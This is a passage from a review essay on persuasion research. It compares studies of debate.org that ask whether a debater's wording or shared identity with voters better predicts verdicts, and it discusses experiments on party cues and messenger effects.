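share of attainable gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (highest possible accuracy − baseline)

Linguistic features can be no more accurate than the text-only ceiling. User features can differ from voter to voter, so their highest possible accuracy is at most 100%. In Politics debates, linguistic features achieve (59.60 − 50.91) / (75.35 − 50.91), or about 36%, of the possible gain over 50.91% accuracy. Speaker match achieves (80.40 − 50.91) / (100 − 50.91), or about 60%.

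The shares below are a new calculation from the published accuracies, not a result that Durmus and Cardie reported.

| Task and debates | Text-only ceiling | Share achieved by linguistic features | Share achieved by user features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion task, Religion debates | 92.86% | 25% | 21% |
| Religion task, all topics | 95.77% | 10% | 13% |
| Politics task, Politics debates | 75.35% | 36% | 60% |
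| Politics task, all topics | 74.53% | 23% | 46% |

Speaker match still clearly predicts better than wording in Politics debates, but its advantage shrinks from more than three to one in points above the baseline to less than two to one as a share of attainable gain. In Religion debates, wording moves slightly ahead on the second measure, although a difference of four percentage points is too small to mean much when the sample sizes are unknown.

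These shares are only a rough correction, because neither upper limit is realistic. A model that uses only speaker match can't reach 100%, because it must predict the same verdict for every liberal in a debate, and some liberals disagree. Its 60% therefore understates how well it uses the information it has. The high ceilings for text in the religion task are also unrealistic. When a debate has one voter, the ceiling is calculated as if text could predict the verdict perfectly, even if the verdict depended entirely on what that voter already believed.

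The 23% in the last row is the least secure figure in the table, because Durmus and Cardie give 74.53% both as the ceiling and as the accuracy of a model that combines opinion similarity with length. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Richer models of the text and the voter

The gap between how well wording and identity predict a verdict also depends on how well a model represents the wording. Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, applied a more powerful approach to 2,606 debates from the same website. They predicted which side more voters said had made the more convincing arguments, leaving out ties and debates decided by a single vote.

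One program labelled each sentence as a fact, a value judgement, a policy proposal, personal testimony or a reference to a source, and identified which sentences supported which. Neural networks then processed the labels and text in order, round by round, so the model could use context and the exchange between the debaters, which a simple count of words or phrases misses.

The full model correctly predicted the winner in 77.28% of debates, against a baseline of 62.62%. Logistic regression with the older linguistic and user features reached 67.41%. The full model's gain over the baseline was about three times that of the logistic regression, and it used no information about the voters. Most of the improvement came from the neural approach to the text, since accuracy was still 75.29% without the argument labels.

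The program's labels matched those of at least one of two human annotators for about 64% of a sample of 1,098 sentences. Even so, the more convincing side used more personal testimony, and the less convincing side made more policy proposals.

Li and colleagues predicted a verdict for the whole debate, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures for individual voters. No text model could beat speaker match in the 2018 Politics debates, because of the ceiling. The religion task left room above 65%, so a better text model might have broken the tie there. But that model might also have detected the debaters' religion from what they wrote, so its higher accuracy would not necessarily have been due to style.

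A fairer test would let the effect of the wording vary from voter to voter. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, did this with a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the voters take the place of students and the arguments take the place of questions:

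probability that voter i favours argument j = σ(αᵢ × φⱼ − βⱼ)

σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The voter's position, α, is a single number that the model estimates from past votes. The model calculates the other two numbers from features of the argument and the person making it. Polarity, φ, measures how strongly the argument divides voters, and β measures how hard the argument is for anyone to support.

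Suppose an argument has a polarity of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.2. For a voter with a position of +1, the sum is 0.6 and the probability of support is about 0.65. For a voter with a position of −1, the sum is −1 and the probability is about 0.27. The model makes opposite predictions from the same text, so the text-only ceiling doesn't apply.

Kornilova and colleagues fitted the model to points verdicts from 1,131 voters who had each voted on at least ten debates. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was 58.1% accurate using the words of the argument, 61.1% using the debater's stated positions on the big issues, and 62.6% using positions and style together. Identity-related information still predicted verdicts better than the argument's words, but by three points instead of 21.

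Several differences could have narrowed the gap. Kornilova and colleagues did not restrict the data to liberal or conservative voters judging a liberal against a conservative. Their model had no access to voters' profiles and considered one side of a debate at a time. They also suspect that debaters' stated positions predicted results well partly because those positions summarise their arguments, which simple word counts capture poorly. If so, some of the benefit of including information about the speaker comes from what it reveals about the speaker's arguments.

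The model was not given voters' political identities, but when Kornilova and colleagues compared its estimated positions with the voters' profiles, liberals and conservatives still separated clearly. The features that divided voters were mostly the debater's stances, such as support for gay marriage or progressive taxation. The features that made an argument more or less popular with everyone were mostly about style and quality. Few features had a strong effect on both division and overall popularity.

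## Why language ranks first in some studies and identity in others

In 2019, Durmus and Cardie studied debate.org again, this time with Liane Longpré, and got the opposite ranking from their 2018 study. They found that the debaters' wording was the better predictor of which debater had won a voter over, and that shared ideology added almost nothing. Other studies of the same website have produced both rankings. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers set up the comparison, especially which votes they counted and what they classed as a feature of the "user".

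### The reversal

Longpré and colleagues kept only voters whose position changed. In 4,360 votes, the voter was undecided before the debate and sided with one debater after it. In another 2,642, the voter switched sides. The model had to predict which debater each voter ended up agreeing with. It was not given the voter's starting side, because someone who switches away from Pro can only end up with Con.

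| Features in the model | Undecided voters | Voters who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 57.43% | 59.42% |
| Audience features | 61.47% | 61.54% |
| Linguistic features | 66.95% | 66.65% |
| All features | 69.01% | 67.22% |

Linguistic features predicted more accurately than audience features by over five points for both undecided voters and switchers, too large a gap to attribute to chance with samples of this size. Adding the audience features to the linguistic ones raised accuracy by about two points for undecided voters and about half a point for switchers.

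Besides speaker match and opinion similarity, the audience features included the voter's gender, whether a debater shared it, how many of the big issues the voter had taken a side on, and how often the voter had changed stance in other debates. The researchers tested what each feature contributed by removing it and refitting the model. Without speaker match, the full model's accuracy for undecided voters fell from 69.01% to 68.99%, a difference of about one vote in 4,360. For switchers it rose from 67.22% to 67.30%, or about two votes.

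A test like this can make a useful feature look useless if another feature carries the same information. Opinion similarity could have replaced speaker match, since people's positions on the big issues largely reveal their politics. But in these data, speaker match did not replace opinion similarity well. When Longpré and colleagues removed opinion similarity from the audience-only model but kept speaker match, accuracy fell to 59.04% for undecided voters and 59.80% for switchers, close to the baselines.

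The best linguistic features also differed between the two groups. The best set for undecided voters left out citations, references to the opponent and swear words. The best set for switchers left out modal verbs, words that signal a subjective opinion, and two- and three-word phrases. Longpré and colleagues take this to suggest that undecided voters respond more to content and decided voters more to style. The evidence for that is thin, because using the other group's linguistic features lowered performance by only 0.7 points for undecided voters and 1.3 for switchers, roughly 30 votes in each case, and the researchers had picked each set because it did well on the same data. It is also debatable whether citing a source is a matter of style.

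### Topics explain little of the difference

Longpré and colleagues called their result surprising and suspected that the range of topics explained it. They had used debates from every category, whereas they said the 2018 study covered only politics and religion. The big issues on users' profiles are mostly political or religious, so agreement on them should be more informative in a debate about abortion than in one about the best film of the year.

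However, in their 2018 study, Durmus and Cardie also ran both tasks on all topics. User features still led, by 17 points in the politics task and by two in the religion task.

The religion task is the closer comparison because everyone in it had changed their stance. User and linguistic features tied at 65.37% on that task. With a wider range of topics, user features had a small lead, which is the opposite of what the topic explanation predicts. Topic affects how much user features help, but it cannot account for the reversal.

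### Who has a match at all

A better explanation begins with the choice of debaters. In the 2018 tasks, speaker match always favoured exactly one debater. Longpré and colleagues describe no such restriction. If both debaters are liberals, or if the voter has not stated an ideology, speaker match does not help the model choose between the debaters.

Gaps in the profiles probably made this common. Durmus counts 8,462 users with one of the site's five most common political labels, fewer than a fifth of the 45,348 in the collection. Even that count includes 1,354 people whose label was "undecided". Regular voters may well have filled in more of their profiles than people who signed up and left, but many votes must still have come from users with no stated politics.

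An invented example shows how much this can lower a good predictor's overall accuracy. Suppose speaker match favours one debater for only a fifth of voters, and is right for 80% of them. For everyone else, the model always makes the same guess, which is right 57% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57%, or 61.6%. That is about what the audience features achieved in the 2019 study, even though the 80% in the example equals speaker match's accuracy in the 2018 Politics debates.

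The two studies therefore measure different things. The 2018 result applies to voters choosing between a debater who shares their ideology and one who doesn't. The 2019 result is closer to a measure of how much profile information helps across a website's actual voters, many of whom reveal little about themselves.

### Why people who switch sides are a special case

Studying only people who switched sides can also hide an influence of shared identity. Suppose 100 liberals read a debate between a liberal and a conservative. Before reading, 80 agree with the liberal and 20 with the conservative. If one in ten of each group switches, eight people move to the conservative and two to the liberal. Only 20% of the switchers end up with the debater who shares their ideology, even though both debaters converted the same share of the readers who initially disagreed with them.

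Now suppose that sharing an ideology makes the liberal debater three times as effective, so that six of the 20 opponents switch to the liberal's side instead of two. The conservative still converts eight, so the liberal wins six of the 14 switchers, or 43%. A model that always picked the matching debater would be right less often than a coin toss. Shared identity has a large effect in this example, but most of the people it could influence were already on the liberal's side and so could not switch to it.

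Undecided voters do not raise this problem, because they could move either way. The audience features improved on the baseline by four points for undecided voters and by two for switchers, which fits the explanation but does not confirm it. Longpré and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing election research that suggests people who call themselves undecided often have leanings that predict how they will vote.

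The same selection should have worked against speaker match in the 2018 religion task, at least in debates where religion shaped people's starting positions. Yet 65% of those voters sided with the debater who shared their religion. Durmus and Cardie did not separate voters who started out undecided from those who switched sides, so some of these voters may have been undecided.

### Why wording did better in 2019

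Longpré and colleagues used the same kinds of linguistic features as the 2018 study, but the features improved their predictions more. In the 2018 religion task across all topics, the best linguistic result, from length alone, was less than four points above the baseline. In the 2019 study, the full set of linguistic features beat the baseline by more than seven points for switchers and more than nine for undecided voters.

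The results may differ partly because the studies had different amounts of data. A model needs only a few cases to learn that voters tend to favour a debater who shares their religion, but it needs many more to set reliable weights for dozens of text features. Longpré and colleagues had about 7,000 votes after dropping the requirement for matching ideologies. The 2018 tasks used stricter filters and probably had far fewer.

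The text-only ceiling was also higher than in the 2018 Politics debates, where it was only 75% because many voters judged the same text and disagreed. The 4,360 votes by undecided voters came from 3,652 debates. Every debate has at least one vote for its more popular side, so a perfect text model would get at least 3,652 votes right, or 84%. The same calculation for switchers gives at least 83%.

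### Experience and past success are not identity

Some of the evidence that "user traits" beat language has little to do with shared identity. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, predicted which debater would receive more points from all voters combined. They used 1,635 debates that did not end in a tie, each with at least three rounds, five voters, and 20 sentences per debater in every round.

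| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 57.23% |
| Length of the text | 58.45% |
| All linguistic features | 60.28% |
| Similarity with the audience | 62.52% |
| Social network | 62.93% |
| Number of earlier debates | 63.54% |
| Share of earlier debates won | 65.78% |
| All user features | 68.43% |
| User and linguistic features | 71.35% |

User features beat linguistic features by eight points, but this supports the 2018 ranking less than it first appears to, because the best single user feature was the debater's earlier success. Similarity with the audience was the weakest of the four kinds of user feature. It beat the linguistic features by only about two points, which is not much in a sample of 1,635. It also covered more than politics and religion, since it included how many voters shared each debater's gender, ethnicity, education and opinions.

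Durmus and Cardie also tested measures of how ideas pass between debaters, adapted from work on Oxford-style debates. These measures predicted winners no better than length did. The researchers suggest that online debaters may not set out their main points in the first round, as speakers on a stage do, so the method has fewer points to track in later rounds.

Durmus and Cardie argue that linguistic and user features complement each other. The better evidence for this is that combining them raised accuracy from 68.43% to 71.35%. Durmus and Cardie also point out that the linguistic model was right in 44% of the debates that the user model got wrong, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because tossing a coin would be right in about half of them.

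A debater's record may itself reflect how well that person writes. Luu, Tan and Smith, in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, tested this by forecasting the winner of a debate without looking at its text. They started from the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A debater rated 1900 has about a 36% chance of beating one rated 2000. After each debate, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising. The lower-rated debater here would gain about 20 points by winning and lose about 12 by losing.

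Luu and colleagues then replaced the ratings with a profile of how each person had written in earlier debates, such as the length of their arguments and their use of emotional words. This profile, which gave more weight to recent debates, forecast winners at least as well as the ratings did, even though it contained no wins or losses. Combining the two worked better still, almost as well as a model that could analyse the debate itself.

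When past success predicts the winner better than wording does, it may partly reflect the debater's skill with words. A record sums up many debates, while the linguistic features in the corpus study described only one. Reputation could also contribute, since voters may recognise a well-known debater. Neither skill nor reputation requires the speaker and reader to share an identity.

Besides identity and style, another useful predictor was whether a debater had issued or accepted the challenge. Those who accepted won almost 59% of the debates that Luu and colleagues studied. The site's users said this was because the person accepting had the last word or could choose which challenger to face.

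Wording predicted a debater's success over their whole time on the site clearly better than similarity did. In *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) paired debaters who had taken part in the same number of debates. One had won at least 70% of their later debates and the other at most 30%, and the model had to predict which was the successful one.

Similarity with the voters gave an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the debater's own language. The debater's social activity on the site, such as comments, friendships and who voted in their debates, gave 0.72. Combining the social and language features with measures of how debaters echoed their opponents' words brought the score to 0.82.

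Durmus and Cardie repeated the test with 957 pairs in which both people had started badly. Similarity fell to 0.53 and language to 0.64, while the social features still reached 0.71. Being active on the site may teach people to argue better, but success may also make people more active and attract voters to their debates.

### What better text models changed

The linguistic features in most of these studies are crude, so a low score for "language" may reflect the features more than the debaters' words. The clearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose neural model of the text reached 77.28% on whole debates. Their simpler models are more useful for comparing text with identity, because the researchers tested those models with and without user features.

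A logistic regression that used only the structure of the arguments predicted the winner correctly in 69.52% of debates, compared with 67.41% for one that used linguistic and user features. Linguistic and structural features together reached 70.48%. With this better description of the arguments, information about the users no longer helped. Adding it gave 70.44%, a difference of about one debate in 2,606.

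The audience's identity may still have mattered, because the study left out ties and near-ties. If four liberals and four conservatives each say that their own side's debater was more convincing, identity explains every vote, but the debate ends in a tie and is excluded. The remaining debates had either broader agreement about who argued better or audiences that leaned to one side.

When most of an audience shares a belief, the text of a debate can look more persuasive than it is. If most voters on a site are atheists, a model can learn that the side quoting scripture tends to lose. It would then be predicting from the audience's beliefs, although its accuracy would be attributed to the text. Something similar could have happened in Longpré and colleagues' study, where the frequencies of individual words were the most important linguistic feature for both groups.

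Better text models do not always help, either. Kornilova and colleagues tried representations that account for a word's context, as Li and colleagues had, and found no benefit over counting words. They predicted how individual voters would judge one side's text, whereas Li and colleagues predicted the majority's view using a model that tracked the exchange between both debaters. Individual votes are probably noisier, and much of an argument's quality may depend on how it answers the other side.

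Kornilova and colleagues found that voters shared some tastes. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.4% when they removed the part of their model that measures an argument's general popularity. That part depended mostly on style and quality, so some of what wording predicts is not specific to any political group.

### The designs compared

The table sets out the choices that matter most. Accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable, because the baselines and tasks differ.

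| Study | Outcome | Voters kept | Topics | Text model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and Cardie, 2018, politics task | Each voter's points verdict | Liberals and conservatives, judging one debater of each kind | Politics | Style and word features | Speaker match 80.4%, language 59.6% |
| Durmus and Cardie, 2018, religion task | Debater who changed the voter's stance | Movers who shared one debater's religion | All | Style and word features | User features 63.0%, language 61.0% |
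| Longpré and colleagues | Side the voter moved to | All movers | All | Style and word features | Language 67.0% (undecided) and 66.7% (switchers), audience features 61.5% for both |
| Durmus and Cardie, 2019, corpus study | Winner on total points | Audiences of five or more | All | Style, word and flow features | All user features 68.4%, audience similarity 62.5%, language 60.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Side more voters found convincing | Audiences with a lead of two or more votes | All | Neural network with argument structure | Text 77.3%; user features added nothing to simpler models |
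| Kornilova and colleagues | Each voter's points verdict | Voters with ten or more debates | Six, including politics and religion | Word counts | Debater's positions 61.1%, words 58.1% |

The outcome each study predicts probably matters most. Luu and colleagues found that most voters kept their original stance, and that most voted for the side they already agreed with. A study that counts every points-based verdict therefore measures a lot of loyalty to existing views as well as persuasion.

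Luu and colleagues avoided this by counting only voters who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still found that debater more convincing. Longpré and colleagues were stricter and counted only voters who changed their stance. The first approach can include voters who admired an argument without accepting it, and the second can hide the influence of identity by leaving out voters who didn't switch.

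Predicting the winner of a whole debate instead of individual votes also makes wording a stronger predictor relative to identity. Suppose five liberals and four conservatives all vote for the debater on their own side. Speaker match predicts all nine votes correctly, but it is only weak evidence of who won the debate, because a single defection would change the winner. The text-only ceiling also disappears, because each debate has only one result to predict.

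Identity therefore ranks first when voters with clear loyalties judge debaters from opposing camps and the analysis includes every vote. Wording does better when the analysis focuses on voters who changed their minds, when profiles are incomplete, or when the model can follow an argument from one round to the next. Votes from people who changed their minds are more relevant to claims about persuasion, and identity has at best a narrow lead in predicting them. Even those rankings measure only prediction, so they cannot establish what caused anyone to change their mind.

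### The limits of one website

All of these studies use data from debate.org, so their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate populations would be. People joined the site because they liked arguing or watching others argue, and they chose which debates to vote on. They may have been unusually willing to reward a good argument from the other side, but they may also have had unusually firm opinions. The data cannot show which tendency was stronger, so it is hard to know whether identity matters more or less elsewhere than it did on the site.

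A small number of enthusiasts also account for much of the data. Of the 42,424 users in Luu and colleagues' data, only 1,284 had completed five or more debates that met the study's conditions. Within that filtered collection, debaters with more than ten debates made up 18.9% of debaters but took part in 66.9% of debates. Luu and colleagues and Kornilova and colleagues both required long histories, which makes it possible to study individuals but makes the sample less like ordinary readers.

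Durmus warns that even the American users, who seem to have been the majority, may not have been representative of their country. The profiles were also unverified and often incomplete. Someone who displays a party or religion on a debating profile may care more about it than someone who keeps it private. If so, the 2018 results describe the voters for whom identity mattered most.

The debates also span a decade, from 2007 to 2017. The meaning of calling oneself a liberal or a conservative could have changed in that time, and the studies that pool all the years would not detect the change. Researchers cannot easily fill the gaps with new votes, since Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Debate.org* (2021) lists the site as closed.

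## What happens when the speaker's identity is assigned at random

Debaters on debate.org chose their own sides, so a liberal debater could pick a position that most liberals hold and defend it with reasons that liberals tend to give. A liberal voter might favour that debater for their shared ideology, the position or the reasons, and predicting the vote does not reveal which one caused it. Durmus therefore describes her findings as correlational. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning the speaker each person sees.

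### Three explanations for the same vote

Suppose a liberal voter reads a debate about raising the minimum wage and gives more points to the liberal debater, who argued for the rise. She may have already supported a higher minimum wage and would have favoured anyone who argued for one. She may have seen on his profile that he was a liberal and trusted him more. Or he may have stressed fairness to low-paid workers, an argument that appeals to liberals whoever makes it.

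Speaker match persuaded her only if the second explanation, trust in the speaker, is correct. If she already agreed, she may not have been persuaded at all. If the argument appealed to her as a liberal, it could have worked just as well coming from a conservative or an anonymous writer.

Speaker match can predict verdicts well without affecting any of them. In an invented example, a liberal argues for a higher minimum wage and a conservative argues against it, before 500 liberal and 500 conservative voters. In each group, 80% already favour the side argued by the debater who shares their ideology. Nobody looks at a profile, and everyone awards the points to the side they favoured beforehand. Speaker match correctly predicts 800 of the 1,000 verdicts, or 80%, close to the 80.40% in the real Politics debates.

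A researcher could keep both texts but swap the profiles, so that the case for a higher minimum wage appears under the conservative's name.

| What decides the votes | Verdicts that match predicts, original profiles | Verdicts that match predicts, swapped profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The side or the argument | 80% | 20% |
| The debater's ideology | 80% | 80% |

Assigning the speaker's identity at random separates the effect of the argument from the effect of who makes it. The 2018 religion task used a weaker remedy, counting only voters who changed their minds. This removes much of the influence of voters' prior beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the speaker or the argument changed their minds.

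The same difficulty arises wherever people choose their own audiences and topics. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* points out that in canvassing, advertising and ordinary conversation, a persuader's gender, race or party is hard to separate from the setting, the relationship and the listener's biases. Random assignment separates them. The groups that see different speakers start with the same mix of opinions, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the speaker. The *attitude shift* is the change in opinion that a message causes, estimated by comparison with a randomly assigned group.

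### A party's endorsement against a policy's content

Party loyalty looks overwhelming in the best-known experiment of this kind, *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). Cohen showed 79 students with strong political views what looked like a newspaper report about a welfare proposal. One version of the proposal offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus help with housing, food, day care and college tuition. The other offered $250 a month and almost none of the extras. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

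On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the proposal 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the benefits were generous or meagre had no detectable effect on which group liked the proposal. The students still said the details had influenced them much more than the views of typical Democrats or Republicans had.

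In a second study, of 54 liberals, those told nothing about the parties' positions preferred the generous policy to the stringent one, by 4.75 to 3.31. The preference reversed among those told that Democrats backed the stringent policy or that Republicans backed the generous one, with 5.00 for the stringent policy and 3.20 for the generous one.

However, these two studies didn't hold the argument fixed, because the reports also quoted politicians from both parties, whose reasons changed with the endorsements. Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals. Their average support for the generous policy was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 when they learned that Democrats opposed it, a drop of 1.13 points. The equivalent drop in the second study, with quotations, was 1.55 points. The endorsement clearly had an effect of its own, but the samples are too small to show how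 much the quotations added.

Party endorsements usually have smaller effects on a broader public. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2023) surveyed American adults on five real issues, such as foreign aid and a sales tax on online purchases. For each issue, they randomly chose which respondents saw Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions. Seeing these positions moved people towards their own side's leader by about half a point on a seven-point scale, in line with earlier research, including John Bullock's 2011 work on party cues.

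Even an effect of half a point may be larger than usual, because Tappin and Hewitt picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. The effect also combines attraction to one leader with any dislike of the other, since respondents saw both leaders' positions.

Among the 773 people who completed a second survey three days later, about 48% of the effect remained, although the plausible range was 10% to 84%. Tappin and Hewitt describe an experiment by the political scientist Alexander Coppock in which a smaller effect had vanished after ten days. By contrast, Coppock and his colleagues found that newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their initial effect for up to a month. The experiments covered different issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests arguments may change minds for longer than endorsements do.

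A party endorsement also differs from a speaker match because it shows where a whole party stands, which is useful information about an unfamiliar policy. A debater whose profile lists "liberal" gives readers only one stranger's opinion.

### The same speech from a president and an actor

A closer test of speaker match keeps the words the same and changes who says them. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, did this with 13,099 Democrats and Republicans around the 2020 presidential election. They took two excerpts from Obama's speeches and two from Trump's. For each president, one excerpt called for tighter immigration control and the other for protecting immigrants. Some participants heard the president, while others heard an actor read the same words and learned only that a president had delivered them. A comparison group heard nothing. Everyone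 then answered 16 questions about immigration, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index.

The words of the speeches accounted for most of the change in opinion. The actor's versions moved opinion in the direction of the speech in seven of the eight combinations of speech and listeners' party, by 2% to 5% of the index's starting level. The president's own voice added a detectable effect in only two combinations, and in both, a president's own supporters heard him depart from his party's usual line.

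| Speech and listeners | Total movement | Share due to the president |
|---|---|---|
| Obama calling for tighter control, Democrats | 7.6% | 44% |
| Trump calling for protection, Republicans | 6.9% | 60% |

In Cohen's first study, too, both parties were more persuasive when they backed the policy people didn't expect of them. With Republican backing, for example, the generous policy averaged 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70.

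Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a formula based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. In simplified form, it is

effect of learning who spoke = (1 − p) × (B₁ − B₀)

Here p is how probable the listener already thought it, after hearing the words, that this speaker had said them. B₁ is what she would believe if this speaker had said them, and B₀ is what she would believe if someone else had. The first factor measures surprise, and the second measures how much more reliable she finds this speaker than the other possible speakers.

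Suppose a Republican would be 60% sure that immigration helps the country if Trump said so, and 50% sure if anyone else did. If she already thought there was a 90% chance that Trump said it, finding out that he did raises her confidence by one percentage point, from 59% to 60%. If she thought there was only a 10% chance, it raises her confidence by nine points, from 51% to 60%.

The formula also shows why a small speaker effect is hard to interpret. A leader's name may add little to a typical party speech because listeners don't care who is speaking, or because they can already guess the party from the speech. In the second case, listeners also associate the actor's version with the party. Debate.org voters could probably guess many debaters' politics from their arguments, so removing the profiles would not have hidden those debaters' politics.

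In the experiment, some participants heard Obama or Trump pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, and this had no detectable effect on their views of immigration. Hearing a leader's voice was therefore not enough to make people think like members of his party.

### Speakers who are not famous

Unlike a stranger on a website, presidents have public records and devoted followers. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compares messengers from the respondent's own party with messengers from the other party. Respondents used scales from 0 to 10 to answer questions about solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

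| Respondents | Extra trust in a messenger from their own party | Extra support for solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Democrats | 1.26 | 0.41 |

Trust in the speaker is therefore part of the explanation, but trust rose about three times as much as support did. A reader can think a messenger is honest and still dislike the proposal. These figures also compare a messenger from the reader's own party with one from the other party, so some of the difference may come from distrust of the other party. If so, a messenger with no known party might do nearly as well as one from the reader's own.

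An effect may also be easier to find with solar geoengineering, because few people have firm opinions about it. On abortion or gun control, a reader already knows what each party thinks and has probably heard the main arguments.

Evidence from real conversations gives less support to the idea that matching the speaker to the listener helps persuasion. Researchers have long suspected that a persuader of the listener's own race or gender seems more credible, perhaps because the two appear to share experiences. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* reports eight experiments, and its title states the result. This counts against the idea that any visible similarity will help, though matching may still have an effect in some settings. The result also doesn't carry over directly to shared ideology, because race and gender indicate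 less about someone's political opinions than party does.

### When readers should rely on the speaker

In the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, how much the speaker matters depends on "elaboration", or how much people think through the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the "central route", and the quality of the arguments largely determines whether they change their minds. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as an expert's title or a familiar party label. Someone about to take out a mortgage might study an article on interest rates closely, while someone with no debts might just notice who wrote it.

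The model predicts that the speaker's identity matters most to readers who are uninterested, distracted or poorly informed. Most theories of persuasion predict the same about a speaker's credibility, according to *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010). Shared identity is only one possible source of credibility; others include expertise and a record of honesty.

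Cohen's third study doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. Conservative students saw both welfare policies side by side, and those who learned that Republicans backed the generous one preferred it. They said they had read just as carefully as students without party information, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 compared with 10.1). They seem to have followed their party without skimming the report. But the analysis included only 28 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort.

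Cohen's explanation is that a party's position changes what a policy seems to mean. A conservative who hears that Republicans support a job-training scheme may see it as helping people help themselves rather than as a handout. The third study gave this idea little support, because party information did not make the thoughts students listed about either policy more positive or more negative. Cohen reports better evidence from a fourth study, in which party information changed people's assumptions about the policy's factual and moral qualities.

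Newer experiments separate the effects of effort and information, which often go together. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This makes sense if the respondents knew almost nothing about the policy, because they would have had little to think about. The result is compatible with Bullock's 2011 finding that people who had information about a policy relied on it at least as much as on party cues.

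*Policy over party*, a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which funds research, includes a caution that some people may use policy details to judge the policy, while others may use them to work out what their own group would think. Identity still guides the opinions of people who do the latter, but through the policy's content. The effect of policy information also varied between issues.

These results suggest that a debater's ideology should matter less on debate.org than a party endorsement does in a short survey, because debate.org voters had several rounds of argument to read and many had chosen to read the debate. This may not apply to people who voted after a quick look at the first round, and the ballots don't record how much anyone read.

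### Whether people resist arguments from the other side

A stronger claim is that identity decides whether an argument can work at all. The usual evidence is a 1979 experiment by psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Each side found the research that supported its own view more convincing, a tendency known as biased assimilation. Participants also said their views had become more extreme.

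The two findings should be considered separately, because people can judge evidence for their own side too favorably and still learn something from the other side's evidence. The claim that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart rests on participants' own reports of how their views changed, without a control group that saw no evidence. On debate.org, biased assimilation could lead voters to award more points to their own side even if the other side's arguments had some effect on them.

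Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand directly tested the stronger claim in an experiment that Halber describes in *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. In September 2021, they recruited more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020 and asked for their opinions on some of 24 policy issues. Before answering, respondents saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, Trump voters might learn that Trump supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, or read a paragraph arguing that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence.

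This design gives two estimates of what the message does:

attitude shift without the leader's position = message only − neither

attitude shift with the leader's position = both − leader's position only

Learning the leader's position influenced people, but the opposing message moved them about as far whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. If loyalty blocked opposing arguments, the message would have moved them less when they knew. The result held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced it in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that it held under several further checks.

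Coppock calls the broader pattern persuasion in parallel. When groups with opposing views receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as they started. The presidential speeches mostly fit this account, since both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the position they heard. If anything, they moved further when a speech opposed their party's position.

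*Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments on vaccination and other health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsers often made people less willing overall to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement pushed different groups in different directions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people. A speaker's identity can therefore reduce support for a message among people who don't share that identity.

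Arguing, rather than party loyalty, may also bias how people process information. Little and Nunnari (2026), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people received information. An unbiased reader should reach the same conclusion whether she sees an endorsement before or after the other facts. If the endorsement makes people read those facts selectively, it should have more influence when it comes first.

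Little and Nunnari found no sign of this with real partisan endorsements of ballot proposals. But when they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal, those who knew their side before seeing the facts were more influenced by that side. Debate.org attracted people who liked to argue, so its voters may have been more prone to this than the public, even when judging someone else's debate.

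### How much speaker match adds

The experiments support the modest claim that readers trust a speaker from their own party more, and that a shared party can shift their opinions somewhat, especially when they know little about the issue or when a trusted leader takes an unexpected position. The experiments do not show that identity generally outweighs the argument. Cohen's first studies come closest to showing this, but they used small groups of committed students and tested the influence of a whole party's position.

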